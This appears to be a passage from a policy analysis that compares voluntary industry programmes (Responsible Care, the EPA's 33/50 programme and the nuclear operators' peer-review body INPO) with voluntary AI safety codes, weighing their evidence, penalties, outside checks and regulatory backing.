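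Later studies disagreed about the rest. Khanna and Damon (1999) found that participation reduced chemical companies' releases, and that the prospect of compulsory standards encouraged them to take part. Innes and Sam (2008) also found reductions, and found that regulators inspected participants less often afterwards. But Gamper-Rabindran (2006) left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals and found no benefit from the programme in several major industries. Economists could not settle the question even with yearly public data on each factory, and nobody has comparable data on AI developers.

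Darnall and Sides (2008) pooled evaluations of several voluntary environmental programmes. Overall, participants improved no more than non-participants, and results were worst where companies monitored themselves.

### Peer review in nuclear power

The most favourable precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the companies that run American nuclear power plants founded in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and rate each plant, and the companies' chief executives learn how their plants compare. In a 1994 study that King and Lenox cite, Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

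INPO cannot close a plant, but the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then carried out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

Operators also had strong reasons to care about one another's safety. After Three Mile Island, they knew that one company's accident could turn the public against all of them. Federal law makes every reactor owner contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible plant's insurance.

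The evidence for INPO's success is weaker in one respect than the evidence against Responsible Care. King and Lenox compared Responsible Care's members with non-members, but Rees could not do the same for INPO because every operator joined. The commission also tightened its own rules in the same years. INPO's inspections may have made plants safer, but Rees could not separate their effect from that of the commission's rules.

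### What the AI codes have in common with them

| Feature | Responsible Care in the 1990s | 33/50 | INPO | Voluntary AI codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | None on compliance, but public data on emissions | Public data on emissions | Inspections by a separate body with staff from other operators | Few, and mostly by permission of the company |
| Penalties | Expulsion, never used | None | Poor ratings, and referral to the regulator | None |
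| Regulator in the background | Existing pollution law, but no link to the code | The EPA, which ran the programme | A regulator that can close a plant | The AI Office and California, since 2026 |
| Shared exposure to one company's accident | Reputation | Little | Reputation and money | Reputation |

When governments announced the Seoul commitments in 2024, the AI codes looked much like Responsible Care, with self-chosen targets and no penalties. The main change since then is that a regulator, the AI Office, can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market. This brings the codes somewhat closer to INPO's position. But AI has no body like INPO that inspects every leading developer and can report poor results to the office. METR's work at Anthropic is the nearest equivalent, and it covers only that company, which can end it.

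An accident at one AI developer can affect the others. The Hugging Face attack led to formal questions for Anthropic as well as OpenAI and increased the pressure for new laws across the industry. But if one developer's model causes a disaster, its rivals will not have to help pay for the damage, whereas nuclear operators would have to after a disaster at another operator's plant.

The small number of leading AI developers is an advantage, because a few companies can watch one another more easily than 1,500 can. Competition between them is a serious disadvantage. Nuclear operators lost little by helping a neighbour improve, because regulation limited economic competition between them, whereas AI developers compete for customers, staff and investors. Competition law may also stop AI developers from punishing one another, a problem King and Lenox identified in the chemical industry. An AI version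 of INPO would therefore probably need a government to authorise it.

AI also lacks an equivalent of the public emissions data. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care was failing only because the law made every factory report the same quantities, whether or not its owner had joined. California's yearly incident totals will be anonymous, so researchers won't be able to use them to check whether companies that made a promise had fewer incidents than those that did not.
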